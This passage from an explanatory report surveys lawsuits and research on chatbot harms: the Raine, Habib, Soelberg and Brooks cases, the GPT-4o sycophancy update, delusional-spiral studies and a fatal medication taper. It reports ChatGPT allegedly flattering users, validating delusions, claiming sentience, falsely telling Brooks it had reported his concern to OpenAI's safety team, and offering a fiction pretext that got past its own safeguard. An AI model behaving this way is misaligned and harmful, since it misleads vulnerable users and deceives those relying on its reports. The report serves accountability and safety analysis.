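The two sides disagree less about the referrals than the headlines suggested. The Raines say ChatGPT added "perfunctory crisis resources" and gently suggested that Adam reach out, then carried on as before. ChatGPT could have made more than 100 referrals without ever interrupting the conversations. Referring someone to a hotline is the easiest action for an operator to take, and it seldom does harm. But if a user has ignored dozens of referrals, the operator has good evidence that another will not be enough.

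According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI also cited Adam's statement to ChatGPT that he had shown "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm", including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before using it. The Raines' own complaint supports this, since it quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This history makes it very hard to argue that ChatGPT alone caused his death. However, the Raines claim only that the product's design was a "substantial factor", and a person can be at risk for years before something makes matters worse.

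MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including trusted ones. OpenAI can use this to suggest that others missed chances to help him. But this evidence comes from what an unhappy teenager told a chatbot that, according to his family, was encouraging him to feel that no one else saw him.

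OpenAI's contractual arguments are weaker. In a passage of the filing quoted by PC Gamer, the company notes that ChatGPT's usage policies prohibit using it for suicide or self-harm. In another, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it attributes the harm partly or wholly to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. Under the test that the Raines invoke, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a reasonably foreseeable way, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. OpenAI will struggle to call suicidal users unforeseeable, because it said in its August post that since early 2023 it had trained its models to respond to people who want to hurt themselves.

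Whether Adam deliberately evaded the safeguards is harder to settle. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company's position is that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings. The Raines quote one such exchange, in which ChatGPT resisted a question but answered after Adam said he was building a character. But they also quote an earlier reply in which ChatGPT, unprompted, invited him to say whether he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle". If the quotation is complete, ChatGPT suggested the excuse that later got him past its safeguard. A jury could reasonably treat that as a design flaw, even if it believed that Adam knew what he was doing.

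Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, responded by accusing OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. The Raines allege that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch the model on May 13, 2024, one day before Google was due to present its rival at an event. This allegation draws partly on press reports, and OpenAI's internal records should show whether it is accurate. The Raines have since filed a *First Amended Complaint*, which keeps the claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

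In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update, OpenAI said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The full transcripts would show when the 100 referrals appeared and what ChatGPT wrote immediately afterward, which matters more than the total number of referrals.

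### The coordinated California cases

On November 6, 2025, six adults and one 17-year-old, or their families, filed seven more suits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025). Their lawyers asked for coordination, which lets one judge manage the evidence and pretrial disputes for related suits from different California counties, though the suits can still have separate trials.

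In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (February 3, 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to combine 12 suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). The lawyers' request describes the first eight, all of which concern GPT-4o and harm that occurred in or after April 2025. Five concern deaths by suicide: Adam Raine, 16; Amaurie Lacey, 17; Zane Shamblin, 23; Joshua Enneking, 26 (32 elsewhere in the same document); and Joseph Ceccanti, 48. The other three plaintiffs, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, survived and allege that ChatGPT caused delusions.

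All eight suits claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices, and the families of the dead also claim wrongful death. Four of those families, though not the Raines, add negligence per se, which lets a plaintiff use the breach of a safety law as proof of carelessness. They cite California's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblins also cite manslaughter, but these are still civil claims for money. They may be harder to prove than a design defect because the plaintiffs would have to show that the company or its staff acted deliberately.

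OpenAI supported coordination. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in a suit over a killing in Connecticut. The coordination order also paused every case until the state assigned a permanent judge, so the Raines, who had sued first, had to wait for the others. Still, there was a strong efficiency argument for coordination, since it would avoid collecting the same evidence eight times. The lawyers expected the eight cases to require testimony from at least 20 company employees and 15 experts, along with terabytes of documents.

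In July 2026, OpenAI faced about two dozen such suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By December 1, the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits. In one suit filed in California in 2026, a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's death (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In another, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

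On October 14, James Gates, Garrett Works, Mariah Hill and the family of Mathias Habib filed four more suits in San Francisco, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Their lawyers expect the suits to join the coordinated group. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, Works and Hill allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which both are recovering.

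Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) summarizes his family's allegations against OpenAI. Like Adam, he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. After he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, it allegedly acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas unprompted. His father, Charbel Habib, told KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. According to the suit, when Mathias began to voice suicidal thoughts in late March, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. On April 22 it allegedly helped him schedule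 social media posts to appear after his death.

This case would be hard to catch with a filter, because a keyword search would classify most of a conversation about Stoicism as a school assignment. The request about the posts would be easier to flag, since Mathias allegedly said outright that they were for after his death. Tech Justice Law says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If that account holds up, OpenAI cannot point to earlier risk factors as it did with Adam, though families do not always know what a teenager is going through.

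The litigation remains at the pretrial stage under Judge Ethan Schulman. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues, as Character Technologies did, that it is a service. If the court agrees, that would remove the strict liability claims. The families can point to the Florida ruling that let Megan Garcia's design claims proceed. As of early December 2026, there is no known decision on the question or trial date.

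### OpenAI's protections for teenagers

OpenAI announced changes within days of the Raines' suit. In an August post, it conceded that it had historically specified "a single ideal model behavior" for users of all ages and had added extra protections for minors only as ChatGPT grew. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it promised parental controls within a month and said it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

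OpenAI introduced the parental controls in September 2025. They include safety notifications to parents about a teenager's use, according to the company's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI later reported that it had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and added break reminders in long sessions. In May 2026 it began offering an optional feature for adults, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user names a friend or relative, whom the company may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern.

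OpenAI has also introduced age prediction, a form of age assurance, and in August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens. Age prediction helps because children can type in a false birth date. It would have added little in Adam's case if, as his parents allege, ChatGPT's memory had already recorded that he was 16. He needed a product that behaved differently once it had that information. An evaluation of the teen protections therefore needs to measure both how often the system mistakes a minor for an adult and how often a correctly identified minor still receives a dangerous reply late in a long conversation.

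Independent evidence is limited. In his written answers to the US Senate, *Questions for the Record* (Raine, 2025), Matthew Raine cited one test, by *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler. Fowler reported on October 2, 2025, that he had broken the new parental controls "in minutes". The test shows that the first version was easy to defeat, but it is more than a year old and predates ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI used its own tests to measure the improvements it reports for long conversations.

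Parental controls help only the families who turn them on, even if teenagers can't get around them. ChatGPT's controls had been available for about seven months when Mathias Habib died. His father said the family had thought he was "totally safe" with ChatGPT, and parents who believe that have little reason to look for the settings.

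## A killing in Connecticut and the evidence on delusional spirals

On August 3, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent months telling ChatGPT about a conspiracy against him and had posted hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through its replies. Adams had never used ChatGPT, according to her estate. Her estate and her son's are both suing OpenAI.

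The suits over Adams and Soelberg concern whether a chatbot can reinforce false beliefs until someone acts on them, while those over Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine concern how a chatbot responded to a boy who talked of suicide. Researchers have since studied this reinforcing effect with real chat logs, a mathematical model and controlled experiments.

### The printer and the car vents

*OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the videos show ChatGPT telling Soelberg that he is not mentally ill, agreeing that people are conspiring against him and saying he has a divine purpose. The chatbot also told him he had "awakened" it into consciousness, and the two exchanged declarations of love.

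Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT made her part of the conspiracy. The complaint, as quoted in The Independent, describes a printer in her home office that blinked when Soelberg walked past. ChatGPT allegedly told him that the printer was a surveillance device and his mother was either knowingly protecting it or acting under "internal programming or conditioning". Soelberg also believed that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. According to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, the estate says ChatGPT treated this as part of a coordinated assassination attempt. ChatGPT allegedly listed more than ten attempts on his life and praised him for evading them.

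If the printer exchange happened as alleged, it was worse than ordinary flattery, because it directed a vague fear at a particular person in the same house. It would also have been hard to catch, because a question about a blinking printer contains no threat. A filter for violent language would let the question through, and probably the reply too. A safeguard would have had to detect that the same user kept asking ChatGPT to decode receipts, shipping delays and cell towers.

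The published chats contain no discussion of killing Adams or of suicide. In December 2025 her estate said OpenAI had declined to provide the full chat history, so the public record consists of what Soelberg chose to film. He may have left out replies that questioned his beliefs, as well as replies worse than the ones he showed. OpenAI called the deaths "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it was improving how ChatGPT recognizes distress, but it did not address the allegations.

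### Two estates in two courts

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in a California state court on December 11, 2025. This was the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide. The bank alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the model's safety testing short, and that OpenAI stopped requiring ChatGPT to reject users' false premises. The suit is now among the coordinated California cases.

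Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, filed a separate suit in federal court on December 29 (Law360, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, 2025). She makes largely the same legal claims as the bank, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, but presents Soelberg, who killed Adams, as another victim of the product.

In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because it overlapped with the state case. OpenAI argued that two suits would waste court resources and produce piecemeal litigation, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). It relied on the Colorado River doctrine, which lets a federal court defer to a substantially similar state case only in "exceptional" circumstances, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be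 halted* (2026) explains.

Judge Richard Seeborg, who had ruled on Meta's Section 230 defense a month earlier, refused on April 13. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, because the two estates have to prove different things. A jury could find that ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions without finding that it caused her son's suicide, or the reverse. OpenAI might also have known of one risk and not the other, and the failure-to-warn claims depend on what it knew or should have known.

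The ruling lets Lyons's suit go ahead alongside the state case. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective, or even whether Lyons has a valid legal claim. But the distinction he drew matters for safety standards, because an operator could detect every mention of suicide and still miss a user who is becoming dangerous to someone else. A standard would need a separate test for that danger. Warnings would not be enough either, since a notice on Soelberg's screen could not have reached his mother, and only a change in how the product behaved could have protected her.

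### Allan Brooks's 21 days

Allan Brooks survived his delusional spiral and has described it. Brooks, 48, founded a recruiting business in Ontario, Canada, and had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes. He says he had no signs or diagnosis of mental illness. His account of what happened in May 2025 comes from Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which his lawyers wrote and no court is known to have tested.

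Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms, and it answered correctly. When he remarked that mathematicians seemed to take "a 2D approach to a 4D world", it called the comment incredibly insightful. He then proposed that numbers can "emerge" over time, and ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics" and called it revolutionary. Within a week it recommended a paid subscription so that they could work "almost like lab partners". Later it told him the theory could break the encryption that protects payments worldwide, and reported simulations in which the theory worked.

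By his own count, Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. He asked whether he sounded delusional, and it answered, "Not even remotely crazy." He asked whether it was stuck in some kind of role-play, and it replied that he had already cracked real encryption keys. When he said that his brother thought he was manic, it said that his brother had not seen the whole process. It also treated his constant self-questioning as evidence that he was not deluded.

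Brooks says he spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, an average of over 14 hours a day. He warned the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other bodies about the danger to encryption at ChatGPT's urging. By then, hardly anything could have counted as evidence against the theory. When nobody replied, ChatGPT told him this was because the discoveries were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him.

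Brooks then described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Stunned, he asked Gemini and other products for more feedback, and came out of the delusion.

This does not show that Gemini is safer. Gemini had only Brooks's description, while ChatGPT was continuing a conversation in which it had encouraged him for weeks. Jain and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro also became more agreeable when it had a memory profile of the user. A fresh ChatGPT session with memory turned off might well have given the same verdict as Gemini. An operator could automatically send a user's extraordinary claim to a second model that has not seen the conversation.

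After Brooks confronted it, ChatGPT eventually wrote that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight". It also listed what he had been through, including skipped meals and calls to security agencies, and his lawyers treat this list as a sign that OpenAI knew about his condition. That inference is weak because a model can produce such a list from the text of the chat without any employee seeing it. A stronger allegation is that when Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the problem to OpenAI's safety team, it falsely told him that it had done so. A user who tries to report a danger and gets a made-up confirmation may stop trying. Inspectors could quite easily test whether a chatbot gives such false confirmations.

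### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Brooks and Soelberg both used GPT-4o, as Adam Raine had. Days before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to that model that overly flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

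Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. If its share drops to 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. Neither signal has changed, so a developer who checked each one separately would find nothing new.

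OpenAI missed the problem in its review before launch. The automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, as one would expect, because it measured whether people liked the answers. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt "slightly off". OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

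OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. On Sunday night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update can't explain Adam Raine's death, which came two weeks before its release, or Brooks's spiral, which took place after its withdrawal. The older GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was less flattering than the update, but if Brooks's quotations are accurate, it still told him for three weeks that he had made a historic discovery. Brooks points to another change that OpenAI made in April, an expansion of ChatGPT's persistent memory. A model can pass a comparison with its predecessor when both are unsafe,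 so regulators need a test with a fixed limit.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying users who said they preferred its warmth. OpenAI (2026) said in January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but with an audience of hundreds of millions, that is hundreds of thousands of people. The company removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said outside developers could keep using the retired models in their own products, so the retirement did not protect users of those products.

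### What 391,562 messages contain

The chats of Soelberg and Brooks may be unusual. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a March 2026 study, looked for common features in the logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some participants answered an online survey. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users, or through referrals from journalists who had corroborated the real-life events in some of the logs.

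The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but some people exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5. The researchers had too little data to compare the two models, though GPT-5 also produced sycophantic and delusional replies.

The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and listed 53 behaviors to count, then narrowed the list to 28. These included a chatbot claiming to have feelings and a user expressing violent thoughts. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team used a Gemini model to score each one from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each behavior, with the three previous messages as context. A score of 7 counted as a match for most behaviors, but those involving harm required a 9.

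The researchers then labeled 560 messages themselves and compared their labels with the model's. The model agreed with the majority of the human raters 78% of the time. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), the model scored 0.57 against the humans, and the humans scored 0.61 against each other. The model's labels are therefore almost as reliable as the researchers' own, but neither set is precise. For the two most serious user behaviors, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. This check removed false alarms but could not recover messages the model had missed.

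The paper says in one place that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic and in another that more than 80% were. Both figures probably overstate the problem, because they count summaries of what the user has just said, which good listeners also give. Such summaries appeared in 36% of the chatbots' messages. More worryingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Brooks. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs.

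The replies to violent thoughts are the most relevant to the Soelberg case. After the 82 confirmed messages expressing such thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper again gives two figures for how often they encouraged or facilitated it, 33% and 17%, which would be roughly 27 or 14 cases. In one of them, a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend talked of killing its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. The chatbots responded better to suicidal thoughts, discouraging self-harm or pointing to outside help 56% of the time, but that is still poor given that operators specifically train their models to do this.

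To see what kept people talking, the researchers also estimated how many more messages would follow each message, based on whether it contained a given behavior and how far into the conversation it came. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average as after a message without it. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the conversation continued for more than 50% longer.

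These tactics may keep users talking, but there are other explanations for the longer conversations. A user who is already in love with a chatbot will write more and draw more affection from it. Within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, the chatbots were 7.4 times as likely to express it themselves, so at least some of the time they were responding to the user. Long conversations may also weaken the safeguards that would otherwise prevent such replies. An operator could separate these explanations by blocking romantic replies for a random half of its users and comparing how long the two groups stay. Outside researchers who have only chat logs cannot run that experiment.

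A more basic limit is that the study covers only people who reported harm, excludes logs with no sign of delusion and lacks a comparison group of ordinary users. If chatbots also describe contented users' ideas as momentous in a third of their replies, that behavior does not explain why only some people spiral. Only four participants gave details such as age and gender, so the study also provides little evidence about who is at risk.

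### How a careful reasoner can spiral

In the logs, flattery and false belief increase together, but this does not establish whether one causes the other. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied this question with a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who revises every belief exactly as probability theory prescribes. If even this person can spiral, then neither carelessness nor illness is necessary for it to happen.

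Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague is sabotaging her work. She asks a chatbot, which mentions a true fact that is 1.5 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. She multiplies her odds by 1.5, which raises her confidence to 60%. A second such fact raises it to 69%. After ten, her odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and she is 98% sure.

Her mistake was to treat the facts as a fair sample when the chatbot had picked them to suit her suspicion. The facts were all true, and her arithmetic was correct. Suppose the chatbot had ten new facts to choose from each time, and each fact had a 60% chance of looking suspicious if the colleague was guilty and a 40% chance if he was innocent. It would then find at least one suspicious fact 99.99% of the time if he was guilty and 99.4% of the time if he was innocent, so each fact it showed her was almost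 worthless as evidence. If she had known how the chatbot chose, ten such facts should have left her about 51% sure that he was guilty.

Chandra and colleagues turned this into a simulated conversation about a single claim that is either true or false. The user starts at 50%, and each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The more confident she is in one side, the more likely she is to voice it.
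2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot replies. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion that the user has just voiced, and invents a fact if neither will do.
4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the reply was impartial.

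The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of conversations when every reply was sycophantic. The researchers cite an earlier estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

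The spiral in this model comes from the loop between the first step and the third, not from any plan to deceive. If a few early replies tilt the user toward the falsehood, she voices it more often, so the chatbot supports it more often, and she becomes surer of it. To check that the loop mattered, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of her opinion. It misled some users too, but fewer at every level, so agreement did damage beyond that done by false information.

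They first tried to stop the chatbot from inventing facts. This reduced spirals but did not end them, for the same reason that the woman in the example went wrong. When a user voices the false belief, an impartial chatbot offers a fact that supports it 40% of the time, so over many rounds the evidence leads the user back to the truth. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot chooses between two facts, and at least one supports the false belief 64% of the time, so the evidence leads the user away from the truth. With the model's settings, this happens to a user who keeps voicing the false belief once about 42% of replies are sycophantic.

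The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be flattering her, so that she had to work out both how sycophantic it was and what was true. This lowered the rate of spirals much further, but the rate stayed above the baseline for an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Heavier flattery was less dangerous because she noticed it and stopped trusting the chatbot. With both remedies combined, spirals still exceeded the baseline once 20% of replies were sycophantic. The truthful chatbot misled a warned user more than the one that invented facts, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

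The paper's title slightly overstates what the model shows. The user in the main simulation reasons perfectly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. The informed user is the better test of ideal reasoning, and she is fairly safe. Because she starts at even odds and correctly understands how the chatbot might behave, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about one time in a hundred, averaged over all levels of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues respond that small rates matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is true, but nobody can convert the rates in a simulation into numbers of real users.

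The simulated user also can't consult a brother, a doctor or a second chatbot, as real people can. But in both cases, the chats include replies that discouraged trust in such sources. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT taught Soelberg to trust nobody else, and ChatGPT gave Brooks reasons to discount his brother's worry. A person who accepts such advice becomes more like the simulated user.

The model shows how a chatbot could lead someone into a false belief even if that person is neither ill nor stupid. The chatbot could do this while passing a strict test of factual accuracy, so regulators would have to check which facts it leaves out and whether its answer changes when the user voices the opposite opinion.

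### Flattery in ordinary conflicts

Real people are also swayed by flattery, at least briefly. Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, though only some of those actions were harmful. The researchers also tested the models on 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature or lying about having sent documents. When the models took a side, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

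The effect on people appeared in three experiments with 2,405 participants. One was the live chats about a real conflict. In the other two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict, then rated how right they felt. The flattered participants rated themselves 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% in the other, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. These effects are larger than those in the live chats, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about imaginary ones.

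In one of these experiments, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. This made no significant difference to how far the flattery swayed them. Participants who considered the adviser objective were swayed more. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine is a popular idea among lawmakers and may have other uses, but the experiment suggests it will not make flattery less persuasive.

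Feeling too sure of oneself after an argument is very far from believing that one's mother is a spy. Still, the effect held after the researchers controlled for participants' personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. Susceptibility to flattery seems to be widespread, not limited to a vulnerable minority.

### Whether the illness came first

A skeptic could accept these findings and still say that people like Soelberg were ill before they started chatting, and in his case the evidence supports this. Legal Insurrection reproduces a passage in which Lyons, who is suing on his behalf, says he was "mentally unstable" when he began using ChatGPT. People with psychosis have long built delusions around new technology. The chat-log researchers cite a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Without ChatGPT, Soelberg might have come to believe that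 the television was sending him messages.

Mania can also lead to heavy chatbot use. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less, talks more and has grand ideas, and a chatbot is available all night. Brooks's 14 hours a day could have been a symptom as well as a cause.

Unlike a television, however, ChatGPT answers questions. Soelberg could ask it about the printer, and it allegedly confirmed his suspicion and added technical detail. Lyons alleges that it reflected his instability back at him "with greater authority". Soelberg's condition, like Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, is evidence that ChatGPT was not the sole cause, but much weaker evidence that it did not contribute.

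Brooks's case is harder for the skeptic to explain. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence. Brooks asked for contrary evidence more than 50 times, and his belief began to collapse soon after Gemini supplied some. He resembles the misinformed reasoner in Chandra and colleagues' model more than he resembles a typical patient with psychosis. However, this account relies on his own complaint, and he may have had an unnoticed vulnerability despite having no diagnosis, since his brother suspected mania.

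Doctors have described at least one patient whose psychosis first appeared during heavy chatbot use. The case report *You're Not Crazy* concerns a woman who took prescription stimulants for attention deficit disorder and had been short of sleep, either of which can bring on psychosis on its own. Her chat logs show that the chatbot repeatedly encouraged her delusions. She recovered in the hospital on antipsychotic medication but relapsed three months later, after she had stopped the medication, restarted the stimulants and continued her heavy chatbot use. Because of these other changes, doctors cannot use the relapse to isolate the chatbot's effect.

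There is therefore fairly good evidence that a chatbot can make an existing delusion worse, but weaker evidence that it can create one in a healthy person. Complete, dated logs would help because researchers could see who introduced each false idea. In Brooks's account, ChatGPT made most of the grand claims while he raised doubts. In the published part of Soelberg's chats, he often raised a suspicion and ChatGPT elaborated on it.

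An operator usually cannot tell whether a user is ill, but for many of these replies it does not need to. A chatbot that tells a man his mother's printer is spying on him gives a false and dangerous answer whether or not he is ill, so a safety standard can prohibit such answers without requiring anyone to diagnose him.

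## Medical advice that allegedly led to injury and death

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died on February 12, 2026, after reducing her epilepsy medication on a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly wrote. Her parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that October. Wan was trying to get well enough to work, and many of her questions were ones people ask a pharmacist. Two other cases, a Florida pastor's lawsuit and a published medical report, also began with ordinary health questions.

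### Bowen Wan's epilepsy medication

The New York Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that Wan had been on medical leave from Amazon since 2021, when her medication stopped controlling her seizures. She started using ChatGPT in 2023 for relationship advice, insurance questions and other things, and by 2025 she was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week.

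In May 2025, Wan asked ChatGPT how a newly prescribed antidepressant would affect her thinking. ChatGPT suggested asking her doctor about alternatives, then helped her write a request for a different drug at a low dose. According to The New York Times, her epilepsy doctor agreed to the switch but warned that such a low dose was unlikely to work. He did not know that ChatGPT had helped with the request. ChatGPT then told Wan that he could prescribe the dose he thought right and she could take less. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports that when Wan asked about doing this without telling him, ChatGPT answered, "yes, you can absolutely do that". ChatGPT called the practice "self-initiated dosage adjustment", but several medical professionals told The New York Times they had never heard the term.

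Amazon laid her off in late 2025. She feared that her slow speech and poor memory would keep her from finding another job, and asked ChatGPT to help her cut down on lamotrigine, her anti-seizure drug. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for stopping the drug completely, later sped it up, and described her new symptoms as part of her recovery.

In early February Wan fell silent during a phone call with her father, for longer than in her earlier seizures. The next day she described this to ChatGPT and asked whether it might not be so serious, and it replied that she did not need to worry so much about her health. After she had stopped the drug, she asked whether to restart it and reduce it more slowly, and ChatGPT told her to take none the next day either, according to 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO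 Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that she raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them.

A neurologist might well have agreed to change Wan's treatment, since trouble with speech and memory is a good reason to review a drug. But stopping an anti-seizure drug can cause more seizures, including dangerous ones. Doctors therefore usually reduce the dose gradually, often while introducing another drug, and reassess the plan if seizures get worse. Restarting lamotrigine after a gap also needs medical advice, because returning straight to the old dose can cause a serious rash. Both of Wan's February questions warranted an urgent call to her doctor. ChatGPT had helped her write to him before and could have done so again.

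The medical examiner attributed Wan's death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a diagnosis doctors use when they find no other cause for the sudden death of someone with epilepsy. Frequent convulsive seizures are the best-known risk factor, and missed medication also raises the risk. Her seizures were poorly controlled before she reduced the drug, and her doctors had considered brain surgery. Her parents' claim that the reduction contributed to her death is plausible, but they will find it hard to prove that she would otherwise have lived.

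凤凰网 reports that OpenAI responded that the model involved was an older one that has since been withdrawn, and that newer models do better. If so, current users are safer, but this would not defeat a claim that the earlier version was defective.

The evidence about what ChatGPT wrote is unusually good because the newspaper obtained Wan's complete chat log, with more than 270,000 messages from February 2023 until her death. Its reporters could therefore look for good advice as well as bad. But Wan wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, so English-speaking readers depend on translation.

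### Scott Winters's pulmonary embolism

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old Florida pastor, survived a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o kept him from getting care. The complaint quotes some of his hospital notes and chat passages that his lawyers chose, but it does not include the full conversations.

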